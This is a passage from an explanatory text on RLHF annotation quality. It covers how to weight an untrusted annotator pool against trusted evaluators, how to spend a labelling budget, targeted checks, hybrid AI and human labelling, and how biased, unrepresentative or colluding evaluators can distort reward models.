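| 0.10 | 0.0098 | 0.0020 | 0.003 |
| 0.20 | 0.0392 | 0.0024 | 0.003 |

Adding the pool always helps at least a little if the developer knows the bias. If the developer has to estimate the bias from the same 100 judgements, adding the pool helps only when the true bias is below about 0.07 and does harm above that. Even then, estimating the bias is much better than counting all judgements equally, as ordinary training does, which is nearly sixteen times worse than the baseline when the bias is 0.20.

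There is a way to use the pool without knowing its bias, provided that the trusted evaluators judge a random sample of the comparisons that the pool has already judged. Suppose they favour the shorter answer in 52 of 100 comparisons. The pool favoured it in 58% of the same comparisons but in 62% of all 10,000. The sample evidently contained slightly too few good short answers, so the developer should raise the trusted figure:

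estimate = T + λ(P_all − P_sample)

Here T is the trusted average, and the other two terms are the pool's averages over all comparisons and over the sample. The pool's bias is the same in both averages, so it cancels. When answers split about evenly, the best λ is roughly 2a − 1, where a is how often the pool agrees with the trusted evaluators. At 77% agreement, λ is 0.54, and the estimate becomes 54.2%.

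This correction, which statisticians call a control variate, multiplies the error by 1 − λ². At 77% agreement, the error falls from 0.0025 to about 0.0018, as if the developer had 141 trusted judgements instead of 100. At 63% agreement, the lowest rate among the large projects, it falls only to 0.0023. The gain is modest, but the developer doesn't need to guess the bias to get it.

### Spending a fixed budget

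Pool answers are cheaper than trusted judgements, so the developer also has to decide how many to buy. By the same arithmetic, N pool answers are worth N/(1 + 4b²N) trusted judgements, where b is the bias. If a trusted judgement costs ten times as much as a pool answer and the bias is 0.02, the first 1,000 pool answers are worth about 385 trusted judgements and cost as much as 100. The next 9,000 add the equivalent of about 200 more, for the price of 900.

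If a trusted judgement costs c times as much as a pool answer, the developer should stop buying pool answers at

N = (√c − 1)/(4b²)

and spend the rest on trusted evaluators. For c = 10, this comes to about 1,350 pool answers if the bias is 0.02 and 54 if it is 0.10. Small budgets therefore go mostly to the pool, and larger ones increasingly to trusted evaluators.

Mallen and Belrose found the same pattern in an experiment with language models. They used questions with two possible answers and an invented currency in which a correct label cost $1 and a weak one, from a small language model, cost $0.10. They trained Llama-3 8B on the weak labels first and then on the correct ones, and looked for the best mixture at each budget. These are the averages over three datasets:

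| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a budget of $257, the best mixture comes to about 135 correct labels and 1,220 weak ones, which splits the money almost evenly. With $1,025, only about $42 went to weak labels.

The experiment favours cheap labels more than many real projects would. The small model that supplied them had learned from 8,000 correct labels, whose cost the budget left out. Its mistakes were also those of a weak but honest labeller, and labels from a pool with hostile annotators could be worth much less. The best plan at the smallest budgets was to buy no correct labels, but a developer who did that with a real pool would have no way to notice if most annotators gave reversed labels.

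### Random checks and targeted checks

Trusted evaluators should judge a random sample of the annotator pool's comparisons to measure how reliable the pool is. They should spend more of their time on comparisons that divide the annotators or leave the reward model unsure when the aim is to improve the model. If the model correctly gives one output a 95% chance of winning, another judgement supplies at most 0.20 nats of information on average, compared with at most 0.69 nats when it correctly gives both outputs an even chance.

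Checking only disputed comparisons underestimates the pool's accuracy because those comparisons are the hardest. Suppose 80% of comparisons are clear-cut and the pool gets 90% of them right, while the other 20% are disputed and it gets 55% of those right. Its overall accuracy is 83%. A developer who checks only disputed comparisons would estimate 55%, and would give each answer a log-odds weight of 0.20 instead of 1.59.

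The developer can get both benefits by dividing the checks between clear-cut and disputed comparisons, then weighting each group's score by its share of all comparisons. With 50 checks on each group, the estimate of overall accuracy is 0.8 times the clear-cut score plus 0.2 times the disputed score. In this example, its standard error is 3.7 points, against 3.8 for 100 random checks, so half of the trusted judgements can go to disputed comparisons without making the estimate less precise. But every comparison needs some chance of being checked. If the trusted evaluators never see the clear-cut ones, the developer cannot work out afterwards how many of those the pool got wrong.

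Targeting can also waste effort on close pairs. When the reward gap is 0.2, a trusted evaluator who follows the Bradley–Terry formula picks the better output only 55% of the time, so one more judgement adds little information. Mallen and Belrose tested targeting by using the correct labels on the questions the model was least sure about after its weak training. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at a budget of $257 but made no difference at $1,025 or $4,097.

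### Checking after the pool has answered

Trusted evaluators should check ordinary comparisons after the untrusted pool has finished judging them. Anyone who can recognise a test can answer well on it and badly elsewhere, so the developer should choose which comparisons to check only after the answers are in, as in the clustering method of Steinhardt and colleagues.

Having the pool judge first also shows which comparisons are disputed, and the trusted evaluators can then judge some of the same comparisons, which the control variate requires. They should not see the pool's answers while they work, since they might drift towards those answers and make the pool look better than it is.

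The drawback, as Mallen and Belrose point out, is that labelling between two stages of training can slow a project considerably. Misunderstood instructions also go uncorrected for longer. Working in batches reduces both problems. For example, the trusted evaluators can judge a few dozen of the comparisons after every thousand answers from the pool, before the next batch begins.

### Choosing which annotator to ask

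A developer who knows something about each annotator can also choose who judges each comparison. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman simulated four annotators, each reliable about a different range of behaviours, and trained simulated robots with PEBBLE. Either a random annotator judged each pair or the one with the highest β for that pair did. Choosing the annotator with the highest β raised the average final score from 259 to 890 in a walking task and from 396 to 756 in a pole-balancing task. The balancing result is uncertain because each average came from only five runs, with standard deviations of over 330.

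Some pairs had no good judge because the two behaviours fell within different annotators' expertise. Daniels-Koch and Freedman therefore tried comparing similar behaviours. This raised the walking score to 950 but lowered the balancing score to 580, perhaps because comparing very similar behaviours gives the reward model little information. A method that also favoured pairs on which several reward models disagreed scored 939 on walking and 794 on balancing. Because the algorithm received the annotators' true β values, the gains are best read as what a developer could achieve with perfect information.

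A less reliable annotator is sometimes the better choice. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023 workshop paper) explains that how often an annotator makes mistakes shows how large the reward gap between two outputs is. An annotator who never errs will pick A over B every time, whether A is slightly or vastly better, but one who sometimes confuses outputs of similar value will pick A 73% of the time if the gap is 1 and 88% if it is 2.

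The Bradley–Terry formula gives the exact trade-off. If p is the annotator's chance of choosing the better output, the information that one answer carries about the size of the gap Δ (its Fisher information) is

β² p(1 − p), with p = σ(βΔ)

A comparison gives the most information about the size of the gap Δ when βΔ is about 2.4, where the annotator is right about 92% of the time on that pair. For a gap of 1, the ideal β is therefore about 2.4, and an annotator with a β of 10 provides only about a hundredth as much of this information. That near-perfect annotator is still more useful for finding out which output is better.

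Barnett and colleagues tested a selection rule based on this idea with simulated restaurant recommendations. The reward was a weighted sum of cleanliness, spiciness and whether the restaurant suited vegans. There were 21 annotators, with β values spread evenly from 0 to 4. For each of 100 random pairs, the rule chose the one annotator whose answer should reduce expected error most. Over 100 repetitions, this rule learned the weights more accurately than always asking the most reliable annotator, asking one at random, or always asking one with a β of 1. It tended to choose annotators with high β values at the start, while it was still learning the order, and lower ones later, when it was learning the sizes of the gaps.

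A weak annotator's mistakes are useful only if the developer already knows β, so none of this is a reason to hire careless people. A developer who thinks β is 1 when it is 0.5 will estimate every gap at half its true size. The simulation used known β values and annotators with no systematic biases. In practice, the developer would first have to measure β by comparing each annotator's judgements with trusted ones.

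Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2026), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, also address when to ask for feedback at all. At each step, their system either acts and earns a reward it cannot see, or pays an annotator to say which of two items is better. It plans several steps ahead, whereas Barnett and colleagues' rule accounted for only the next answer.

At each step of the main test, the system either recommended one of three conferences to a student or asked one of three professors which kind of paper was more relevant. One professor answered at random, another was barely better than random, and the third was almost always right. Freedman and colleagues ran 20 versions of the problem 25 times each, for 1,000 steps per run. Their planner earned more reward than systems that gathered answers for the first 50, 100 or 200 steps and then stopped learning, and it estimated the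 papers' relevance more accurately. Those systems also found the best conference, and two recommended it about as often as the planner did, but they spent more steps exploring. When the planner could choose when to ask but not which professor to ask, it typically failed to find the best conference.

A second experiment replaced the professors with COVID-19 tests of different prices: a symptom survey at $1.20, an antigen test at $42 and a PCR test at $62. The system had to find the better of two vaccines while keeping infections low during the trial. A baseline that gave out vaccines at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more than the planner because it spent nothing on testing, but it never learned which vaccine was better. Similarly, a developer who judges a training run only by its short-term results could cut the trusted evaluators first.

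Freedman and colleagues also show how to estimate β when it is unknown. The method needs two items whose order is already known, and it computes the log-odds of the annotator choosing the better one. The pair serves as a check item that the annotator judges many times. In 100 simulations with true values of 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061, which they call accurate. This corresponds to a typical error of about 0.25, small enough to distinguish these two annotators but not two of similar quality. The planner works only with a small table of possible rewards, and adapting it to a neural reward model remains future work.

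### Experts for the doubtful comparisons, AI judges for the rest

Language models are now the cheapest source of judgements, and developers can use them to label most comparisons while people label those that are difficult for the models. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested this division in *RLTHF*, using Anthropic's comparisons and OpenAI's summarisation data. They first had GPT-4o label every comparison and trained a reward model on its labels. They then ranked the comparisons by how far the reward model scored the chosen output above the rejected one.

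The method keeps a label when a large positive gap suggests it is right, and reverses it without asking anyone when a strongly negative gap suggests it is wrong. People judge comparisons close to the reversed ones, where the labels are least reliable. The method then trains the next reward model on these human answers, each counted four times, and on the labels that look safe, leaving out part of the doubtful middle. It then repeats the cycle.

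The reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on Anthropic's data, with human labels for 6% of the comparisons (about 9,700). On the summarisation data, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7% (about 6,500). Compared with labelling comparisons at random, each human label raised accuracy 15.9 times as much on Anthropic's data and 5.3 times as much on the summarisation data. Language models trained on the resulting labels also did slightly better than models trained on human labels alone. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, they beat a reference model 58.1% of the time on Anthropic's data, against 55.7%, and 62.3% of the time on the summarisation data, against 60.2%.

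Choosing the right comparisons explains only part of this gain. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues started with labels from the weaker GPT-4o mini and ran five rounds on Anthropic's data. Accuracy ended at 75.7% without any human labels. It reached 75.8% when they added targeted human labels but didn't give them extra weight or leave out doubtful labels. The full method, which did both, reached 87.7%. A few thousand good labels evidently have little effect among many bad ones unless the developer gives them more weight, as the bias–variance formula would suggest.

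Xu and colleagues also simulated the experts instead of recruiting new ones. They trained a reward model on the original human labels, reversed the 25% of Anthropic's labels and 20% of the summarisation labels that contradicted it, and used the resulting labels both as the experts' answers and to measure accuracy. Because the simulated experts always agreed with one reward model, another could learn from them unusually easily. Real trusted evaluators, who often disagree with one another, would probably produce smaller gains.

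Like self-labelling, the method can also miss errors that the model makes consistently. If GPT-4o consistently prefers longer answers, its wrong labels will look safe, and people will check almost none of them. Xu and colleagues do have people check a few of the safest-looking labels at the start, which is enough to notice a serious misunderstanding. But these make up fewer than 0.1% of the data, too few to find a bias that affects one label in a hundred. A random sample of 300 safe-looking comparisons would have a 95% chance of including at least one such error, and checking it would take little work compared with collecting 9,700 human labels.

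*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses comparisons that people have already verified to decide which others to relabel. Skywork's human annotators built this trusted set. They could use search engines and AI assistants but had to make the final judgement themselves. Language models labelled a much larger set for training. Whenever the reward model contradicted a trusted label, the system fetched up to eight similar comparisons from the unverified data for relabelling. It fetched fewer when the reward model was right, for example three if the model had given the trusted answer a 70% chance and one if it had given it 90%. Because the search starts from trusted labels, it can find errors that the reward model makes with complete confidence, as long as the trusted set contains an example of them.

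The trusted comparisons also guided the relabelling. Before relabelling a comparison, the language models received similar ones with their human labels, so each trusted judgement could influence many machine judgements. After eight rounds and about a million comparisons, the process continued without people. It used the best reward model so far and another trained only on human-verified data together to choose which of the remaining labels to keep. It kept 26 million of 40 million comparisons.

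A model with 8 billion parameters trained on this data averaged 79.3% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open reward model in the comparison, which had 70 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues report that both the amount of data and its quality contributed, and that removing either the human labels or the guidance those labels gave the language models made the results worse. They also used the trusted set to select the best version of the reward model, so accuracy on that set probably overstates how accurate the model is, but they kept a separate set of human judgements to check each round.

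## What happens when the trusted evaluators are biased or unrepresentative?

Methods that apply a few trusted judgements to a large pool of comparisons also spread any mistakes in those judgements. Skywork, for example, gave its language models trusted labels to guide them in relabelling similar comparisons, so one bad label could have produced many more. Weighting annotators by their agreement with trusted evaluators carries the same risk, because it shifts weight towards annotators who share the trusted evaluators' faults and away from those who don't.

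### Four faults in a trusted set

A small trusted set can mislead by chance. This kind of error is the easiest to fix, because it shrinks as the developer collects more judgements.

A bias that the trusted evaluators share, such as a preference for longer answers, does not cancel out when their judgments are combined. The task itself can cause such a bias. Casper and colleagues note that asking people to choose text that satisfies certain constraints can lead them to prefer evasive answers. Trusted evaluators who follow the same instructions as the pool may well make the same mistake.

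Trusted evaluators who judge well can still leave some topics or languages uncovered. If a topic makes up 1% of the comparisons, a random sample of 100 for them to label has a 37% chance of containing nothing about it. The developer then has to rely on weights measured on other topics. If none of the trusted evaluators reads Portuguese, having them label more comparisons won't help with answers in Portuguese.

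Finally, a trusted evaluator may be careless or hostile. If 10% of candidates are bad and the developer picks five at random, the chance of picking at least one of them is 41%. One careless evaluator does limited damage. If that evaluator guesses on a fifth of the check items, an annotator who is right 80% of the time scores 74%, and the weight of their answers falls from 1.39 to 1.05. Annotators who guess still score 50%, so the ranking of annotators stays the same.

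A hostile evaluator can do more harm by working with annotators in the pool. If the evaluator judges after the pool has answered, they can copy the answers of a few accomplices. Accomplices who are right 80% of the time then score 84% overall, while equally accurate honest annotators score 78%. This gives the accomplices a third more weight, which they can use later.

Having several trusted evaluators judge the same comparisons helps expose a careless one, who will disagree with the others unusually often, but it does not expose a bias they all share.

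### How weighting amplifies a shared bias

Suppose the longer answer is wrong in 20% of comparisons. The trusted evaluators choose the longer answer in those comparisons and the correct answer in the rest. Sixty per cent of the pool always choose the correct answer, and the other 40% share the trusted evaluators' bias.

The accurate annotators agree with the trusted evaluators 80% of the time, which gives them a log-odds weight of 1.39. The biased annotators agree every time, which would give them an infinite weight, so the developer caps their estimated accuracy at 95%. Their weight is then 2.94.

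When ten annotators judge one of the conflicting comparisons, the six accurate ones have a combined weight of 8.3 and the four biased ones 11.8, so the weighted vote gives odds of about 32 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer. With equal weights, the correct answer would win six votes to four. With these weights, the biased annotators win whenever they make up more than 32% of the pool.

In this example, the wrong answer still wins on average if every annotator in the pool departs from their own standard 20% of the time, which changes the weights to 0.75 and 1.39.

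Testing the reward model on further judgements from the same trusted evaluators would hide the problem. A model that had learned the equal-weight majority's answers would always be right but agree with the trusted evaluators on only 80% of comparisons, while one that had learned the weighted answers would always agree with them but be right on only 80%. The developer would therefore measure a 20-point improvement from weighting, even though accuracy had fallen by 20 points.

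### Evidence that evaluators judge differently

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared experts with crowdworkers on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two screened experts and two crowdworkers. In 2,885 of the comparisons, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. In this subset, the experts disagreed with the crowdworkers 23.6% of the time, counting ties, and picked the opposite winner 9.2% of the time. On a second dataset, MT-Bench, the researchers who had built it disagreed with recruited experts on 30.5% of 246 items where each group agreed internally, and picked the opposite winner on 8.5%.

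Chance could explain much of this. Two people are a small sample, and the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of all comparisons. If 80% of experts and 80% of crowdworkers preferred the same answer, and nobody chose a tie, a unanimous pair of experts and a unanimous pair of crowdworkers would still pick opposite winners 11% of the time. The results are therefore better evidence against relying on two experts per comparison than for a difference between experts and crowdworkers as groups.

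Jha also found that the experts' and crowdworkers' labels ranked six AI models in the same order, because many of the differences between the labels cancelled out in the averages. This is little reassurance to a developer, since a reward model learns from individual comparisons rather than from averages.

Differences between evaluators are harder to attribute to chance when they run in one direction. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowdworkers with trained experts on 21 aspects of empathy and found that the crowdworkers gave higher average ratings on 18 of them. The median agreement between the two groups was 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

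Experts in the same field can also differ systematically. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists used the same rubric to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. The reliability of their ratings ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the usual acceptable minimum of 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Some consistently gave higher ratings than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

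In interviews, each psychiatrist explained a coherent approach. One put safety first, another prioritised keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasised cultural context. A developer who had hired only one of them would have got a consistent trusted set and might never have noticed that it reflected one of several professional philosophies. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each approach is.

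Asking experts to write down their criteria may not solve this. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to make a language model reproduce the scores that nine experts gave to business proposals. Without any information about the expert, the model matched one expert's scores 34% of the time and another's 2%. The researchers also edited the model using each expert's background, and adding the expert's stated criteria to that information made the model less accurate for seven of the nine. The experts wrote their criteria after scoring, so some may have been rationalising. The model may also have applied the criteria poorly.

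Culture also affects judgements of safety. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) analysed eight datasets that recorded where raters came from. They grouped countries using surveys of values, such as how much people emphasise tradition. In six datasets, a rater's cultural group helped predict their ratings even after accounting for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity.

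They then divided countries into four broad groups and looked for items that a majority of exactly one group would probably consider unsafe. These made up roughly 10% of most datasets. One was a comment criticising the Roman Catholic Church. None of the 8 raters from more secular countries found it harmful, but all 5 from more traditional countries did. Trusted evaluators drawn only from the more secular countries would have marked it safe.

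The 10% figure is rough. Some groups had as few as three ratings for an item, and a stricter threshold reduced the share to about 3%. On average, culture explained less than 5% of the differences between raters, so one person from each culture would be a poor substitute for a varied group.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who rated answers to questions about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. Models trained on different groups' ratings behaved differently. But people within each group also disagreed considerably. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) models demographic groups as applying different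 safety rules, but does not claim that identity causes the differences.

Some disagreements never appear in a trusted set because the responses that evaluators compare are too similar. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that preferred values varied widely within every country. The English responses of 21 language models matched only 41% of these preferences. When the researchers drew four responses from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included a response with traditional values, so a trusted evaluator who preferred such a response could not have chosen one from the other sets.

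Developers can't rely on job titles to find good trusted evaluators either. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), participants decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for other crowdworkers and 80.8% for local students. The recruitment platform may not have made clear what kind of expertise the researchers wanted. A better way to choose evaluators is to give candidates a short test on comparisons with verifiable answers.

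### When is disagreement with a trusted evaluator an error?

Whether a dissenting annotator is wrong depends on the role the developer has given annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* describes three roles: extending the designers' preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge, supplying evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, and exercising authority as a representative sample of the public.

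Steve Coyne, who wrote the paper, suggests which role suits which question. The last column follows from the roles:

| Question | Suitable role | If an annotator disagrees with the trusted evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Should the system sound excited or neutral? | Extending the designers' preferences | The annotator has misjudged what the designers want |
| Is this dose of medicine correct? | Evidence about facts | Either may be wrong, and someone can check |
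| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from a song? | Evidence about a community's views | The answer shows that views differ |
| Should the system say who won the 2020 US election, or refuse to answer? | Authority | The annotator has cast a legitimate vote |

Check items suit questions about facts or the designers' preferences. Coyne advises against them where annotators represent a community's views or have authority of their own. A developer that recruits people to represent the public and then removes those who disagree with its staff defeats the purpose of recruiting them. If it also tells the public that representative annotators made the decisions, it appears to have given them responsibility that it has kept.

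The same agreement rate can therefore mean different things in different projects. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning their models to their own preferences as researchers, so disagreement with them counted as an error. They generally preferred candidates who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, so the crowdworkers' 63% agreement with researchers is not by itself evidence of bad work.

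Developers have good reasons to keep a fixed standard even where people disagree. They are responsible for what their systems do, and Coyne argues that leaving decisions to annotators can blur that responsibility. Companies also have a legitimate interest in how their products respond to users. A fixed standard also helps with security, because a developer who accepts every consistent minority as legitimate has no defence against colluding annotators.

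One reason to protect minority judgements is that people often notice harms to their own group that outsiders miss. Even careful trusted evaluators may see nothing wrong with an answer that insults a group they don't belong to. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, argues that majority voting silences minority views, and that measures of agreement give developers an incentive to remove the people who hold them.

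Negative weights can train a reward model against a minority's views, which is worse than ignoring them. Suppose members of one group disagree with the trusted evaluators on 70% of comparisons about offensive language. Their answers get a weight of −0.85, so the reward model learns to favour what they find offensive.

Keeping minority judgements may also improve training. Ali and colleagues found that training on every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than training on majority votes. Part of that gain may have come from more training examples, since the 1,761 answers had 5,475 separate toxicity ratings.

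The strength of each case depends on whether the question has a correct answer regardless of what people think. If annotators disagree about a dose of medicine, protecting the minority view is useful only until someone has checked the dose. If they disagree about what is offensive, more judgements from one group of trusted evaluators can't show how another group would react. Many judgements of harm involve both kinds of question, so Coyne recommends collecting separate feedback for each. This multiplies the cost of the trusted set and doesn't settle how much each kind of feedback should count in the final reward.

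### Using several trusted groups

A developer can recruit several trusted groups separately and score every annotator against each of them. Suppose three groups judge the comparisons in the length example and only one group has the bias. Accurate annotators score 80% against the biased group and 100% against the other two, while biased annotators score 100% against the biased group and 80% against the others. If the developer uses each person's median score, accurate annotators get a weight of 2.94 and biased ones get 1.39, which reverses the amplification.

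The median also protects against a hostile group. If attackers independently have a 10% chance of controlling each group, they control at least two of the three only 3% of the time. However, the median discounts a trusted group that represents a minority, just as it discounts a biased one. To protect the minority, the developer could use each annotator's highest score, so that agreeing with any one group is enough. Attackers would then need to control only one group, and they have a 27% chance of controlling at least one.

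This works only if the groups are independent, because three teams that follow the same misleading instructions will make the same mistakes. Dividing the trusted judgements also makes each score less precise. For example, splitting 300 check items among three groups raises the typical error of an annotator's score against each group from about 3 percentage points to 5.

### Estimating the trusted evaluators' reliability

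When a developer fixes the trusted evaluators' β at 1, no evidence from the pool can lower it. The developer could instead estimate their reliability along with everyone else's. In the length example, a method that started from equal weights would follow the accurate majority, estimate that the trusted evaluators were right only 80% of the time, and stop favouring the annotators who shared their bias. But this again depends on an honest majority, since a majority that reversed its labels would make the trusted evaluators look unreliable.

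Even a strong initial belief in the trusted evaluators gives little protection. Suppose the developer is 99.9% sure that the trusted evaluators as a group are honest rather than reversed, and 70% sure that each pool annotator is honest. Because of the sign ambiguity, only these initial beliefs can decide between the reward and its reverse. The trusted evaluators contribute odds of 999 to 1, and each pool annotator contributes odds of 7 to 3. If reversed annotators outnumber honest ones by nine, they outweigh the trusted evaluators. An attacker could create that majority with a few fake accounts.

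It is safer to estimate the trusted evaluators' reliability from evidence that the pool can't influence, such as how often the evaluators agree with one another. If two equally good evaluators make independent mistakes and agree on 68% of comparisons, each is right about 80% of the time. An annotator who agrees with each of them 74% of the time is then right about 90% of the time, because some of the disagreements are the evaluators' mistakes. This method corrects for the evaluators' random errors, but to correct for a shared bias, the developer needs comparisons whose right answer someone can look up.

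### Limiting how much any annotator counts

In the length example, the biased annotators won because agreeing perfectly with the trusted evaluators gave them so much weight. A lower cap on estimated accuracy makes this harder:

| Cap on estimated accuracy | Highest weight | Share of biased annotators needed to outvote the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.60 | 23% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 32% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 39% |
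| 85% | 1.73 | 44% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 50% |

If 40% of the pool is biased, a cap of 85% is enough for the accurate majority to win. These figures come from arithmetic, not from trials with real annotators.

The cap also reduces the influence of annotators who really are excellent. Suppose attackers answer just well enough to score 70% on the check items, which gives them a weight of 0.85 each. An annotator with a weight of 2.94 can outvote three of them, but only one with a cap of 80%. The cap does little to restrain an attacker with many accounts, because it applies to each account separately.

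The developer can also set a lower limit of zero, so that the reward model ignores dissenting annotators instead of learning the opposite of what they say. This makes sense for questions about values. But the reward model then can't learn from annotators who consistently answer in reverse, including attackers, whose feedback could otherwise improve it.

Removing annotators is riskier than giving them less weight. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common filters on two datasets with known spammers, who made up 15% of annotators in one and 19% in the other. The filters often removed people who disagreed instead of spammers, and once they had removed more than about 5% of annotators, the average ratings moved further from those of the genuine annotators. Most spammers were indistinguishable from other annotators, and those who stood out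 tended to give the same answer every time.

All three filters relied on the annotators' own answers, so the study leaves open how well check items would have worked. It shows that unusual answers to questions of opinion are weak evidence of bad faith. The dataset with 15% spammers was about the safety of chatbot conversations, where a developer would particularly want to keep dissenting views.

### Checking each topic and reviewing dissent

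The developer can set a minimum number of check items for each topic and language to cover topics that a random trusted set would miss. Thirty items on each of ten topics would take 300 trusted judgements. Saakyan and colleagues also recommend recruiting raters from different cultures, using the country where they were born or have lived longest as a guide. They trained a language model to find items on which raters from different cultures would disagree. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed items and false alarms, was 0.72, compared with about 0.67 for flagging every item. The model could therefore help a little in choosing check items, but it could not replace varied evaluators.

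Check items on a topic are useful only if they offer a real choice between responses. In the five-country survey, asking one model for four responses that represented diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%.

Separate scores for each topic prevent an attacker from earning trust on recipes and using it on medical advice, but they are less precise because each uses fewer check items. About 18% of annotators guessing at random would score at least 60% on 30 check items, while almost none would do so on 300. The developer can reduce this risk by shrinking each topic score towards the annotator's overall score, though that lets some trust carry over between topics.

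If a large cluster of annotators agree with one another but disagree with the trusted evaluators on a topic, the developer should investigate. The developer can give some of the disputed comparisons to new evaluators who don't know which side gave which answer. If the new evaluators would side with one group 80% of the time, seven judgements are usually enough to show which group it is. These judgements should come from several people outside the original trusted group, ideally including some whom the answers would affect. For questions of fact, the developer should look up the answer.

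Colluding annotators can deliberately trigger such a review. If their cluster keeps its normal weight during the review, they can still influence the reward model. If the developer sets the cluster's weight to zero, they can only waste the trusted evaluators' time, but a sincere minority under review also loses its influence until the review ends.
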